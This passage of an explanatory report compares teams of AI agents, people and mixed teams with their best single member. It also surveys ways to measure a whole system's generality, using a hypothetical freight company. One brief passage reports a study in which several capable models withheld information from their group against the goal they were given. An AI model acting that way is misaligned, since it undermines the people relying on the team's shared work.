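The standard version of Garicano's model also assumes that solvers can solve everything their workers can, and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption because people and AI can have different kinds of knowledge. A hierarchy can then solve problems that neither could solve alone. For instance, dealing with a delayed shipment may require both the software's information about customs rules and the dispatcher's connection to a farmer with an empty barn. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical studies support many of the theory's main implications, but the theory came from studying human organizations.

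### When a team does better than its best member

Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, held that a group's achievement depends on its task, its members' resources and motivation, and how they coordinate. Jorgensen (1973) tested this model in *Group Size* and gives its central rule, that actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process losses. Potential productivity is what the same people would achieve if their separate efforts were combined perfectly. Process losses arise when people coordinate badly, or try less hard because nobody can tell who did what. Later psychologists added process gains, because working in a group can also improve what its members contribute.

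The potential depends on the type of task. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe three of the types that Steiner distinguished:

| Type of task | What sets the group's potential | Effect of adding members on the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all members' work | Rises steadily |
| Disjunctive | The best member's answer | Rises, but by less each time |
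| Conjunctive | The weakest member's performance | Tends to fall |

Suppose the freight company has three dispatchers who can process 30, 20 and 10 orders an hour. If they divide routine orders among themselves, their potential is 60 an hour. They might lose 10 through duplicated work and still process 50, compared with 30 for the fastest of them alone. If all three have to check every order, they can process only 10 an hour. If they have to choose one plan for dealing with a strike, their potential is the best plan any of them would have made alone, and they fall short of it if they choose another.

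Groups often reject a correct answer that one of their members has found. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance of three-person US Air Force crews. When the pilot, who had the highest status, had found the correct answer before the discussion, one crew in ten failed to adopt it. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it, a third failed to. Groups are less likely to reject a correct answer when everyone can immediately recognize it, as with the combination to a lock.

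On an additive task, a team can outperform its best member even if its members work together badly. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck imagine four people who can each pull 100 kg alone but only 105 kg together. The group outperforms its best member but wastes nearly three-quarters of its 400 kg potential.

A team can also beat its best member by combining different skills. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an invented example in which a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The work needs both skills, so competence is measured by their harmonic mean, 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), which is low if either skill is low. The coder and the writer each score 1.8 alone, but their team averages 5 at each skill and so scores 5.

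The example also has a coordinator, who scores only 1 in both coding and writing but helps others work together. Alone, the coordinator would produce about 2.3 units of output. In a team with three coders and three writers, the coordinator raises total output from about 83 units to 91. An assessor who tested everyone separately would rate the coordinator lowest and miss this contribution.

### What could change when the members are AI

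Imas and colleagues distinguish competence, which raises output at every team size, from coordination, which determines how output changes as a team grows. In their example, output per member is highest when the team has

1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

members, where *y* measures how well they coordinate. Coders and writers have a *y* of 0.75, which gives a best size of 6. At 0.95 it would be 34. Once *y* reaches 1, output per member keeps rising however large the team becomes.

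Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so more competent members wouldn't make a larger team worthwhile. They would in the pair model, where if *c* is 1 and each member adds 20 units instead of 10, the best size rises from 10 or 11 to 20 or 21. The difference arises because each pair subtracts a fixed amount of output in the pair model, while coordination takes a share of output in this one. Researchers could find out which model fits AI teams better by testing teams of several sizes, first with a weaker AI and then with a stronger one that coordinates equally well.

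AI may reduce coordination costs. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of a model share the same training, can pass on all their working notes instead of a summary, and can pursue a common objective without careers of their own to protect. Agents can also write and read messages much faster than people. If these advantages matter in practice, AI teams should be able to grow larger than human teams before extra members stop helping. Imas and colleagues call it an empirical question whether *y* will reach 1 for AI, and note that existing AI teams often coordinate badly.

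According to Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, groups that brainstorm together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. AI agents that write to a shared file simultaneously shouldn't have this problem.

But an agent still has to read what the others write. *Artificial Organisations* compares the limits on human attention with a language model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. If 100 agents each wrote 2,000 words an hour, each would have to read 198,000 words an hour to follow all the others. Shared memory makes all this text available, but something has to select the parts that matter.

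In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work as small companies, each with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The agents had shared files and a message board, and could receive a channel's messages in full, see short previews or mute the channel. The companies developed hierarchies during training. In software projects, the share of hired agents with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%. We would expect this if communication still took significant effort, even among copies with a shared memory.

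Copying could also remove part of the benefit of having a team. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. For three copies of a model that all fail on the same problems, the chance would still be only 50%. Teams of different models should therefore do better than teams of copies on disjunctive tasks, provided that the models are similarly capable and the team can recognize a correct answer.

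Resolving conflicting information will probably continue to take work. If the route planner's records show a free truck but the document reader has just processed an email about its broken engine, a shared memory will contain both claims, and a person or system has to check which is true. Information also goes out of date. *The Headless Firm* (2026) treats how quickly this happens as a second influence on a firm's best structure, alongside coordination cost. Checking might take up a larger share of the work as AI makes answers easier to produce.

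Faster communication also doesn't settle who has the authority to act. If the quoting service and the dispatcher can both promise the last free truck, they may make conflicting promises sooner. Researchers could give one AI team clear rules about who may book each truck, let every agent in another team book any truck, then speed up both teams' messages and count the double bookings. If unclear authority causes problems separately from slow communication, the second team should still have more double bookings when every agent can read all the others' messages.

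## When do teams of AI agents and people outperform their best member?

A simple way to test whether a team is worth the effort of coordinating it is to give the same work to a single agent and compare the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 260 configurations, each combining a language model, a way of organizing agents and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web browsing, office work, software engineering, command-line tasks and crafting objects in Minecraft.

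Every configuration had the same prompts and tools and a matched computation budget, so that a team couldn't win just by doing more work. Most teams had three agents, each allowed fewer steps than an agent working alone.

### Five ways to organize agents

A single agent does all the planning and acting, with one continuous memory. The four kinds of team differ in who can communicate with whom. Suppose the freight company wants to know whether to buy a rival. Independent agents would each write a report without seeing the others' work, and a program would join the reports without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator would give each agent a different question, check the answers and send out new questions, for up to five rounds. In a decentralized team, the agents would debate for three rounds and try to agree. A hybrid team would have an orchestrator, but its agents could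 also message one another.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Central | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, the three kinds of team whose members communicated did about as well as a single agent, but took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response).

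### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The averages combine very different results across tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the 80.8% gain in finance means the rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
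| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

To explain the two extremes, Kim and colleagues examined records of what the agents did. In one finance task, a single agent searched for news of a merger, skimmed the company filings, and then followed leads one after another without searching broadly enough. Under central coordination, one agent analysed news and regulation, another searched the filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. This worked because the agents could answer their questions separately, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

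Crafting is different because each step depends on the one before. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a stone wall, put six blocks on the crafting grid and make the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. But looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team needed only the agent that did the crafting. The task was too small to divide, and the team used much of its budget on messages about it.

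This example explains the 50.3% drop under central coordination better than it explains the 70.0% drop with independent agents, which send each other no messages. Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of independent agents to uncorrected errors. In crafting, each agent also had fewer steps to finish the whole sequence, which may have contributed to the drop.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derived this figure from an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and several measures of coordination. In the equation, the benefit of adding agents depends mainly on

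0.040 − 0.236 × *P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

A team has less room to improve on a strong agent. It can raise the score of an agent that completes 90% of tasks by at most 11% in relative terms, but could almost triple the score of one that completes 35%. Teams lose some performance to coordination in both cases, and this loss is more likely to exceed the gain when the agent is strong.

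On the software and command-line benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It also roughly fits three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web browsing. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 45% when working alone to 48% with the best kind of team, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%.

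But the threshold is imprecise. The 0.040 in the formula is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and office work gained slightly from debate even though single agents already completed 62.9% of those tasks. The 0.236 also stops being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark (*p* = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result that passes this stricter test is that a single agent's success predicts success in general, which doesn't show that strong agents gain less from a team. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

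An assessor of the freight company could use the threshold to decide what to test first. If one agent can already resolve most customs disputes, the assessor might not expect three to do much better. But a single agent's score on port strikes could badly underestimate what a team can do if one agent rarely resolves them.

### More turns and more errors

Kim and colleagues express a team's extra turns as overhead, which was 58% for independent agents, 263% for decentralized teams, 285% for central coordination and 515% for hybrid teams. They also fitted a curve to the number of turns in a team of *n* agents:

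turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. A single agent taking 7.2 turns could use about 670 tokens a turn, but a team of ten would have about 30, hardly enough for a sentence or two.

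Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little capacity for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. Yet in a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven. Their conclusion also relies on a curve extrapolated from small teams. And a company that expects a large gain can raise the budget.

In the study's records of what agents did, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under central coordination, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes before combining the answers. These trace-level figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, and an assessor should use this figure to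 estimate how often a team will fail.

To classify the errors, Kim and colleagues built on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Specification failures come from poor instructions or badly designed roles, as when nobody tells the freight company's route planner that a driver must rest. Misalignment failures occur between agents, as when a quoting service ignores the route planner's warning about a closed road. Verification failures occur when a team doesn't check its work properly and, for example, confirms a delivery date that nobody has compared with the schedule. People who labeled failures with the taxonomy agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement.

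A better model might not fix a bad handover between team members. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, coordination failures such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 1.8% under central coordination and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules. Agents also forgot facts they had already established less often under central coordination, at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

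### How far the results can be trusted

Kim and colleagues' equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. A much simpler equation, which uses only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360. The detailed measures of coordination therefore add very little to the prediction. The full equation is better at ranking the arrangements, and its top-ranked arrangement was the best one in 87% of held-out configurations. But it wrongly ranked hybrid teams first for all three of the newer models.

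The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so a typical success rate could be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. The main experiments used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. If the threshold holds, more tasks will rise above it as models improve, but people will also give those models harder tasks.

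It is also unclear how well the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues report that single agents had about five times as many successes per token as hybrid teams but nearly the same success rate, so the two can't have used the same total number of tokens. Perhaps the match covered reasoning but not messages. If teams did use more tokens, the comparison favored them, and their poor average is stronger evidence against them.

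### More agents or more spending?

Many reports of successful teams compare several agents with one attempt by a single agent. A team of five that debates for two rounds makes about ten calls to a model, so it might win only because it has more chances to find the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to see what happens when a single model also gets more attempts.

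One of these studies, by Choi and colleagues, covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. When five agents voted on their first answers, they were right 74.7% of the time, a gain of 7.7 percentage points. After debating, they were right 71.5% of the time, so debate reduced the gain to 4.5 points.

In the nine studies, 123 teams beat a single model that answered once, but 53 of them no longer beat it when it could also answer several times and vote. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single models given repeated attempts or the same budget as the team.

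Debate can lower accuracy if agents with the right answer give it up. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two probabilities. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of abandoning it. If half the agents start out right, 60% are right after one round. If 85% start out right, only 81% are. The turning point is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, above which debate lowers accuracy. The model treats the two probabilities as fixed, though in reality an agent's chance of switching probably depends on how many others disagree with it. Still, the model suggests one reason why strong agents might gain less from working together.

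Agents that all read the same prompt have no new facts to give each other. Discussion may improve their reasoning, but a single agent could use the same computation to reason alone. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several linked steps. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when one agent can't make good use of everything in its context, or when the team can use more computation.

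This helps reconcile the studies of debate with the large gains in finance. Kim and colleagues' finance agents had tools and looked in different places, so each could find information the others hadn't seen. The freight company would probably gain little from having three agents discuss the same customer email, but it might gain much more from having them contact three different ports.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave web development tasks to between 1 and 32 agents. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use kept rising as they added more. The study didn't measure whether larger teams built better software, so it can't show that eight is the best team size.

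Wu and colleagues then built a structured team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. It completed 84% of the required functions across five tasks, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that gives agents roles such as architect and engineer. But the team used about four times as many tokens. In a separate comparison, the team and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code both used about 7,400 tokens. The team completed 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%, but the team took about a third longer. Most of the team's large advantage over MetaGPT could therefore come from using more tokens.

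Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* that teams outperform a solo agent on longer projects but cost three to seven times as much. A team of 17 agents using a mix of models came within 1.4 points of a strong team of five identical agents and cost 70% less. On a different set of tasks, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team only tied with a single agent despite using two to three times the computation.

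### Teams of up to a hundred agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that coordination itself can help. It compares teams of agents with the same number of agents working separately, with 12 hours for each group. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips, writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and developing an attack on a web browser. An automatic scorer rated every attempt and kept the best. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with 27 billion parameters.

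The teams had no manager or assigned roles. Agents worked in separate environments but could post notes on a shared forum at any time. On 8 of the 12 tasks, a team of ten beat the best of ten agents working alone. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, the team averaged 79.0 and the best of ten solo agents averaged 69.1. Since both groups had ten agents and the same amount of time, the difference must come mainly from what the agents shared.

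On the same task, doubling a single agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score by only 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, which cost the same as one agent for 12, raised the average score by 5.4 points.

But larger teams weren't always better. Wang and colleagues ran teams of up to 100 agents on four of the tasks, and scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The best of ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

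A short calculation shows why several small teams do well. If scores follow a bell curve, we can expect the best of 100 attempts to be about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10 to be about 1.54 above it. In the network task, solo agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are therefore

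100 solo agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7

10 teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1.

The ten teams beat the solo agents because their higher average more than makes up for having fewer attempts. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it can't benefit from one lucky attempt among several. The calculation predicts a 12.7% advantage for the ten teams, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. The calculation is less reliable where scores don't follow a bell curve, and it predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks.

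Extra agents help only if their work isn't all the same. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. For some teams this number keeps growing with team size, but for others it reaches a ceiling, after which another agent adds almost nothing.

Testing one agent would have missed much of what these teams could do. In the proof task, a solo agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100 and a team of ten averaged 23.2. The best of 100 solo agents scored 19.0, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. On four of eight tasks, teams of small models also beat GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, at the same price. An assessor who looks only at the strongest model a company can use could therefore underestimate what the company can do with cheaper ones.

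All of these tasks had a scorer that could pick out the best result. The freight company would have to choose one of ten plans for a port strike before seeing which works best, and a bad choice could erase the benefit of having ten teams.

Wang and colleagues also found that teams did worse when one agent assigned the work, whereas central coordination worked best for Kim and colleagues' finance tasks. The type of work may explain the difference. A coordinating agent can easily divide a financial question into news, filings and operations. But nobody knows at the start which approach will make a program faster, and a coordinator that assigns approaches too early could stop agents from following up a promising discovery.

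### Who is the best member?

Whether a team outperforms its best member depends on what "best" means. It could mean the model that does best on average, which a company can identify in advance, or whichever model does best on each question, which a company can usually identify only once someone knows the answers.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. They report that teams fell short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1%, but they defined the expert as the best model for each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at least one member would have been right on 47.5% of questions, and the team was right on 28%. The best single model scored 29%, so the team almost matched the member a company would have chosen to work alone. On a mathematics benchmark, the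 team did clearly worse than the best single model, scoring 63% against 73.5%.

When the researchers told the team which model had the most expertise on each question, its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 36%. The team then beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, though it still used only part of its members' knowledge. A company wouldn't normally have this information, so the result shows how much a team could gain from a good way of identifying the right expert.

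Teams also wasted expertise when they knew who had it. In an exercise borrowed from psychology, teams of models ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. One member, the expert, received the official reasoning for every item. The teams' rankings had about 80% more error than the expert's own ranking would have had, whether or not the teams knew who the expert was. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew would land on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point and then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

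Pappu and colleagues found that teams did worse the more they compromised in this way, and that larger teams fell further behind the expert. In the earlier human studies they cite, groups usually matched the expert once they knew who the expert was. But because the teams compromised, a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage. If the freight company's services all gave weight to one another's assessments, a single faulty service might do little harm, but the only service that had detected a fraud might also be overruled.

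Some capable models also fail to help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximize their group's revenue and could share information without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing from doing so, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. An assessor therefore can't use members' separate scores to predict how well a team will work.

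### People working with AI

Before agent teams became common, most research on mixed teams studied one person with one AI system. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. It includes only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Studies often leave out one of these, usually AI alone.

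Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 69%. A company that compared the team only with people working alone would conclude that the partnership was a success, although the AI was more accurate by itself.

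The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI tended to help. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

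The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis, combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with an effect size of −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text, the effect size was +0.19, which is significantly higher than for decisions but not clearly different from zero. Only about a tenth of the measured effects came from creation tasks. One possible explanation for the difference is that a person and an AI can divide the work of writing a report, whereas in most decision experiments both answer the whole question and the person then chooses between the answers.

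A hypothetical test at the freight company shows how this choice can waste a good answer. The clerk judges correctly whether an invoice is genuine 70% of the time, and the software does so 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 63% of invoices and they disagree on 34%. Suppose the clerk makes the final decision and picks the right side in 60% of disagreements. The pair is then right on

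63% + 0.6 × 34% = 83.4%

of invoices, which is much better than the clerk but worse than the software. To beat the software, the clerk would have to pick the right side in more than 79% of disagreements. With perfect choices the pair would reach 97%, so the two do have complementary knowledge. The clerk just can't tell often enough which of them to believe.

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them used anything like a current language model. Recent evidence on stronger models often lacks one of the three comparisons. METR's 2026 pilot, for example, compared people using two different models but didn't measure what either model could do alone. Epoch's tests covered only models working without people.

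Results from 2023 could also reverse as AI improves. If the freight company's software had been right on only 70% of invoices, like the clerk, the two would have disagreed on 42%. If the clerk still resolved 60% of those disagreements correctly, the pair would have been right on 74.2% of invoices, more than either alone. When the software improves to 90%, the pair also becomes more accurate, but the clerk's decisions now make it less accurate than the software alone.

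## How can the generality of a whole system be measured?

The clerk and the software only judged invoices. Generality concerns many jobs, so an assessor of the freight company needs results for several kinds of work and a way to combine them. Suppose the assessor runs test jobs of six kinds with the employees and the AI together, then with the AI alone, and then with the employees alone. A job succeeds if the customer gets an acceptable result by the deadline. The dispatcher still handles most exceptions. The success rates are as follows.

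| Kind of work | Everyone | AI only | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Planning routes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Quoting prices | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Customs disputes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Damaged loads | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Strikes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Researchers have proposed measuring general intelligence by how well a system performs across many environments, how broadly it exceeds a set standard, its profile of abilities, and how efficiently it learns. They designed most of these measures for a single person or machine.

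### Performance in every environment

The Legg-Hutter score, which inspired the definitions in *From AGI to ASI*, comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It is the sum, over all computable environments, of

2^(−*K*) × *V*,

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts 2^10, or 1,024, times less.

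These weights could hide the information an assessor most wants about an organization, such as how much it depends on its dispatcher during a strike. If a strike takes ten more bits to describe than an ordinary route, the score will depend almost entirely on ordinary routes, and removing the dispatcher will hardly change it.

Nobody can calculate *K* exactly, so an assessor would have to use a sample of simulated environments. The staff and software would all have to work inside the simulation, and each test would have to start afresh. The assessor can reset the software, but a dispatcher who faces a simulated strike on Monday will still remember it on Tuesday. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong", so the assessor would have to build any deadline or budget into the environments.

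Some researchers have tried simplified tests of this kind on groups. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), a master's thesis, aimed to contribute to an intelligence test for groups of AI agents but called a complete test far too ambitious. In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) asked how the effectiveness of a group compares with that of its members working in isolation. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2022) scored groups of artificial agents on abstract tasks of varying complexity and divided the result by the number of agents. Some cooperative groups were significantly more intelligent per agent than others. Dividing by the number of agents helps check that a large group isn't scoring higher only because of its size, but abstract tasks for simple agents are very different from customs disputes.

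### Breadth above a standard

A simpler approach is to count the kinds of work a system does well enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a 2024 scale by Morris and colleagues that compares a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of these adults on most tasks, an "expert" system matches the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system matches the 99th.

The result can depend on the standard chosen. If the freight company must succeed at 60% of jobs, it passes in all six kinds of work with everyone present and in three without people. At 75%, it passes in four with everyone present and still in three without people. At 85%, it passes in two either way, so the employees seem to add nothing.

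Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality itself, in five levels above a null level for systems that can't perform any task:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks |

The route planner alone is at G.1. The four services together could be at G.2, because all their work concerns freight, or at G.3, because reading an invoice and planning a route take different abilities. With the employees included, the company could claim G.4 or higher.

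To use either scale on an organization, an assessor would need a list of tasks that wasn't drawn from the organization's own business. Testing the company only on its six kinds of work wouldn't tell the assessor whether it could also teach chemistry or run an election campaign. The assessor would also have to set the standard and group the tasks before the test, because splitting ordinary route planning into ten kinds of work would make the software look much broader without giving it any new ability.

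### A profile of abilities

Psychologists usually test the abilities behind many tasks instead of the tasks themselves. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapt this method to AI. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide intelligence into ten abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
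- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

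This test is hard to apply to an organization. Hendrycks and colleagues base it on the abilities of one educated adult, so a company with three capable employees might score close to 100% even with its software turned off. The profile would be more informative if the assessor tested the company without its people.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think some outside tools mask a weakness. In their view, a model that looks up facts in a database still lacks a memory that learns from experience. Hutchins would count the cards and dials as part of the cockpit's memory. His approach seems better for a distributed system, provided the tools will be available when the system acts. An assessor could test the company with and without its databases to see how much it depends on them.

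How much help the system gets during the test also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether performance in response to prompts is enough. If an employee has to tell the software which service to use at every step, the employee is doing much of the planning that the test is meant to measure.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

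When a system's scores on ten abilities are added up, an excellent score in mathematics can compensate for having no memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, because a system's weakest area can limit everything else it does.

Without people, the freight company's arithmetic mean falls from 0.78 to 0.48. By that measure, it is about three-fifths as capable as before. The geometric mean, which multiplies the six rates and takes the sixth root, falls from 0.78 to 0 because the software can't handle strikes at all.

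Fourati treats these as two members of one family of averages. For success rates *s*, the general formula is

(average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* penalize weaknesses more heavily. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The freight company's score on the same measure falls from about 0.78 with everyone present to about 0.16 without people.

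Fourati's calculation replaces every zero with one in a million, so that a single zero doesn't make the score zero. With this floor, the company's geometric mean without people is about 0.05. With a floor of one in a thousand, it would be 0.15. No test can show which floor is right. If the software failed at all 20 simulated strikes, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, which would put the geometric mean at 0.35.

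How tests are grouped also affects the score. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the parts of GPT-5's score for reasoning about new problems and got 70%. Fourati took the geometric mean of the same parts and got 19% with the original weights and 5% with equal weights. As evidence for the stricter measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than its arithmetic mean to the roughly 10% and 18% it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, since there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of human ability.

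Which average is better depends on what the assessor wants to know. The geometric mean is useful for judging whether the company could run without its employees, because it reflects how serious an obstacle a zero for strikes is. That zero may be irrelevant to how much harm the software could do, since software that can't resolve a strike can still pay a fraudster. A low geometric mean is therefore no reassurance about what a system can do in its best areas. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% could have no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence.

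### Every task up to a given difficulty

All these averages ignore how hard the tasks are. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty. That level is the agent's capability, which can be low. On this view, an assistant that could do every simple task but no hard ones would be very general.

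Let ψ(*h*) be the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*. Capability Ψ is the area under the curve of ψ, and the spread is

√(2*M* − Ψ²),

where *M* is the area under *h* × ψ(*h*). Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Suppose the freight company compares two systems on jobs with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first does every job up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it. Its capability is 5 and *M* is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The second does half the jobs at every level, because it handles anything to do with roads, however hard, and nothing to do with ports. Its capability is also 5, but *M* is 25, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. Both systems do half the jobs, but an assessor can predict the first much more easily, because if it can do one job, it can do any easier one.

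In one comparison, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two of the programs solved some very difficult series but had lower generality than most of the people, because they failed at easy series that followed a different pattern.

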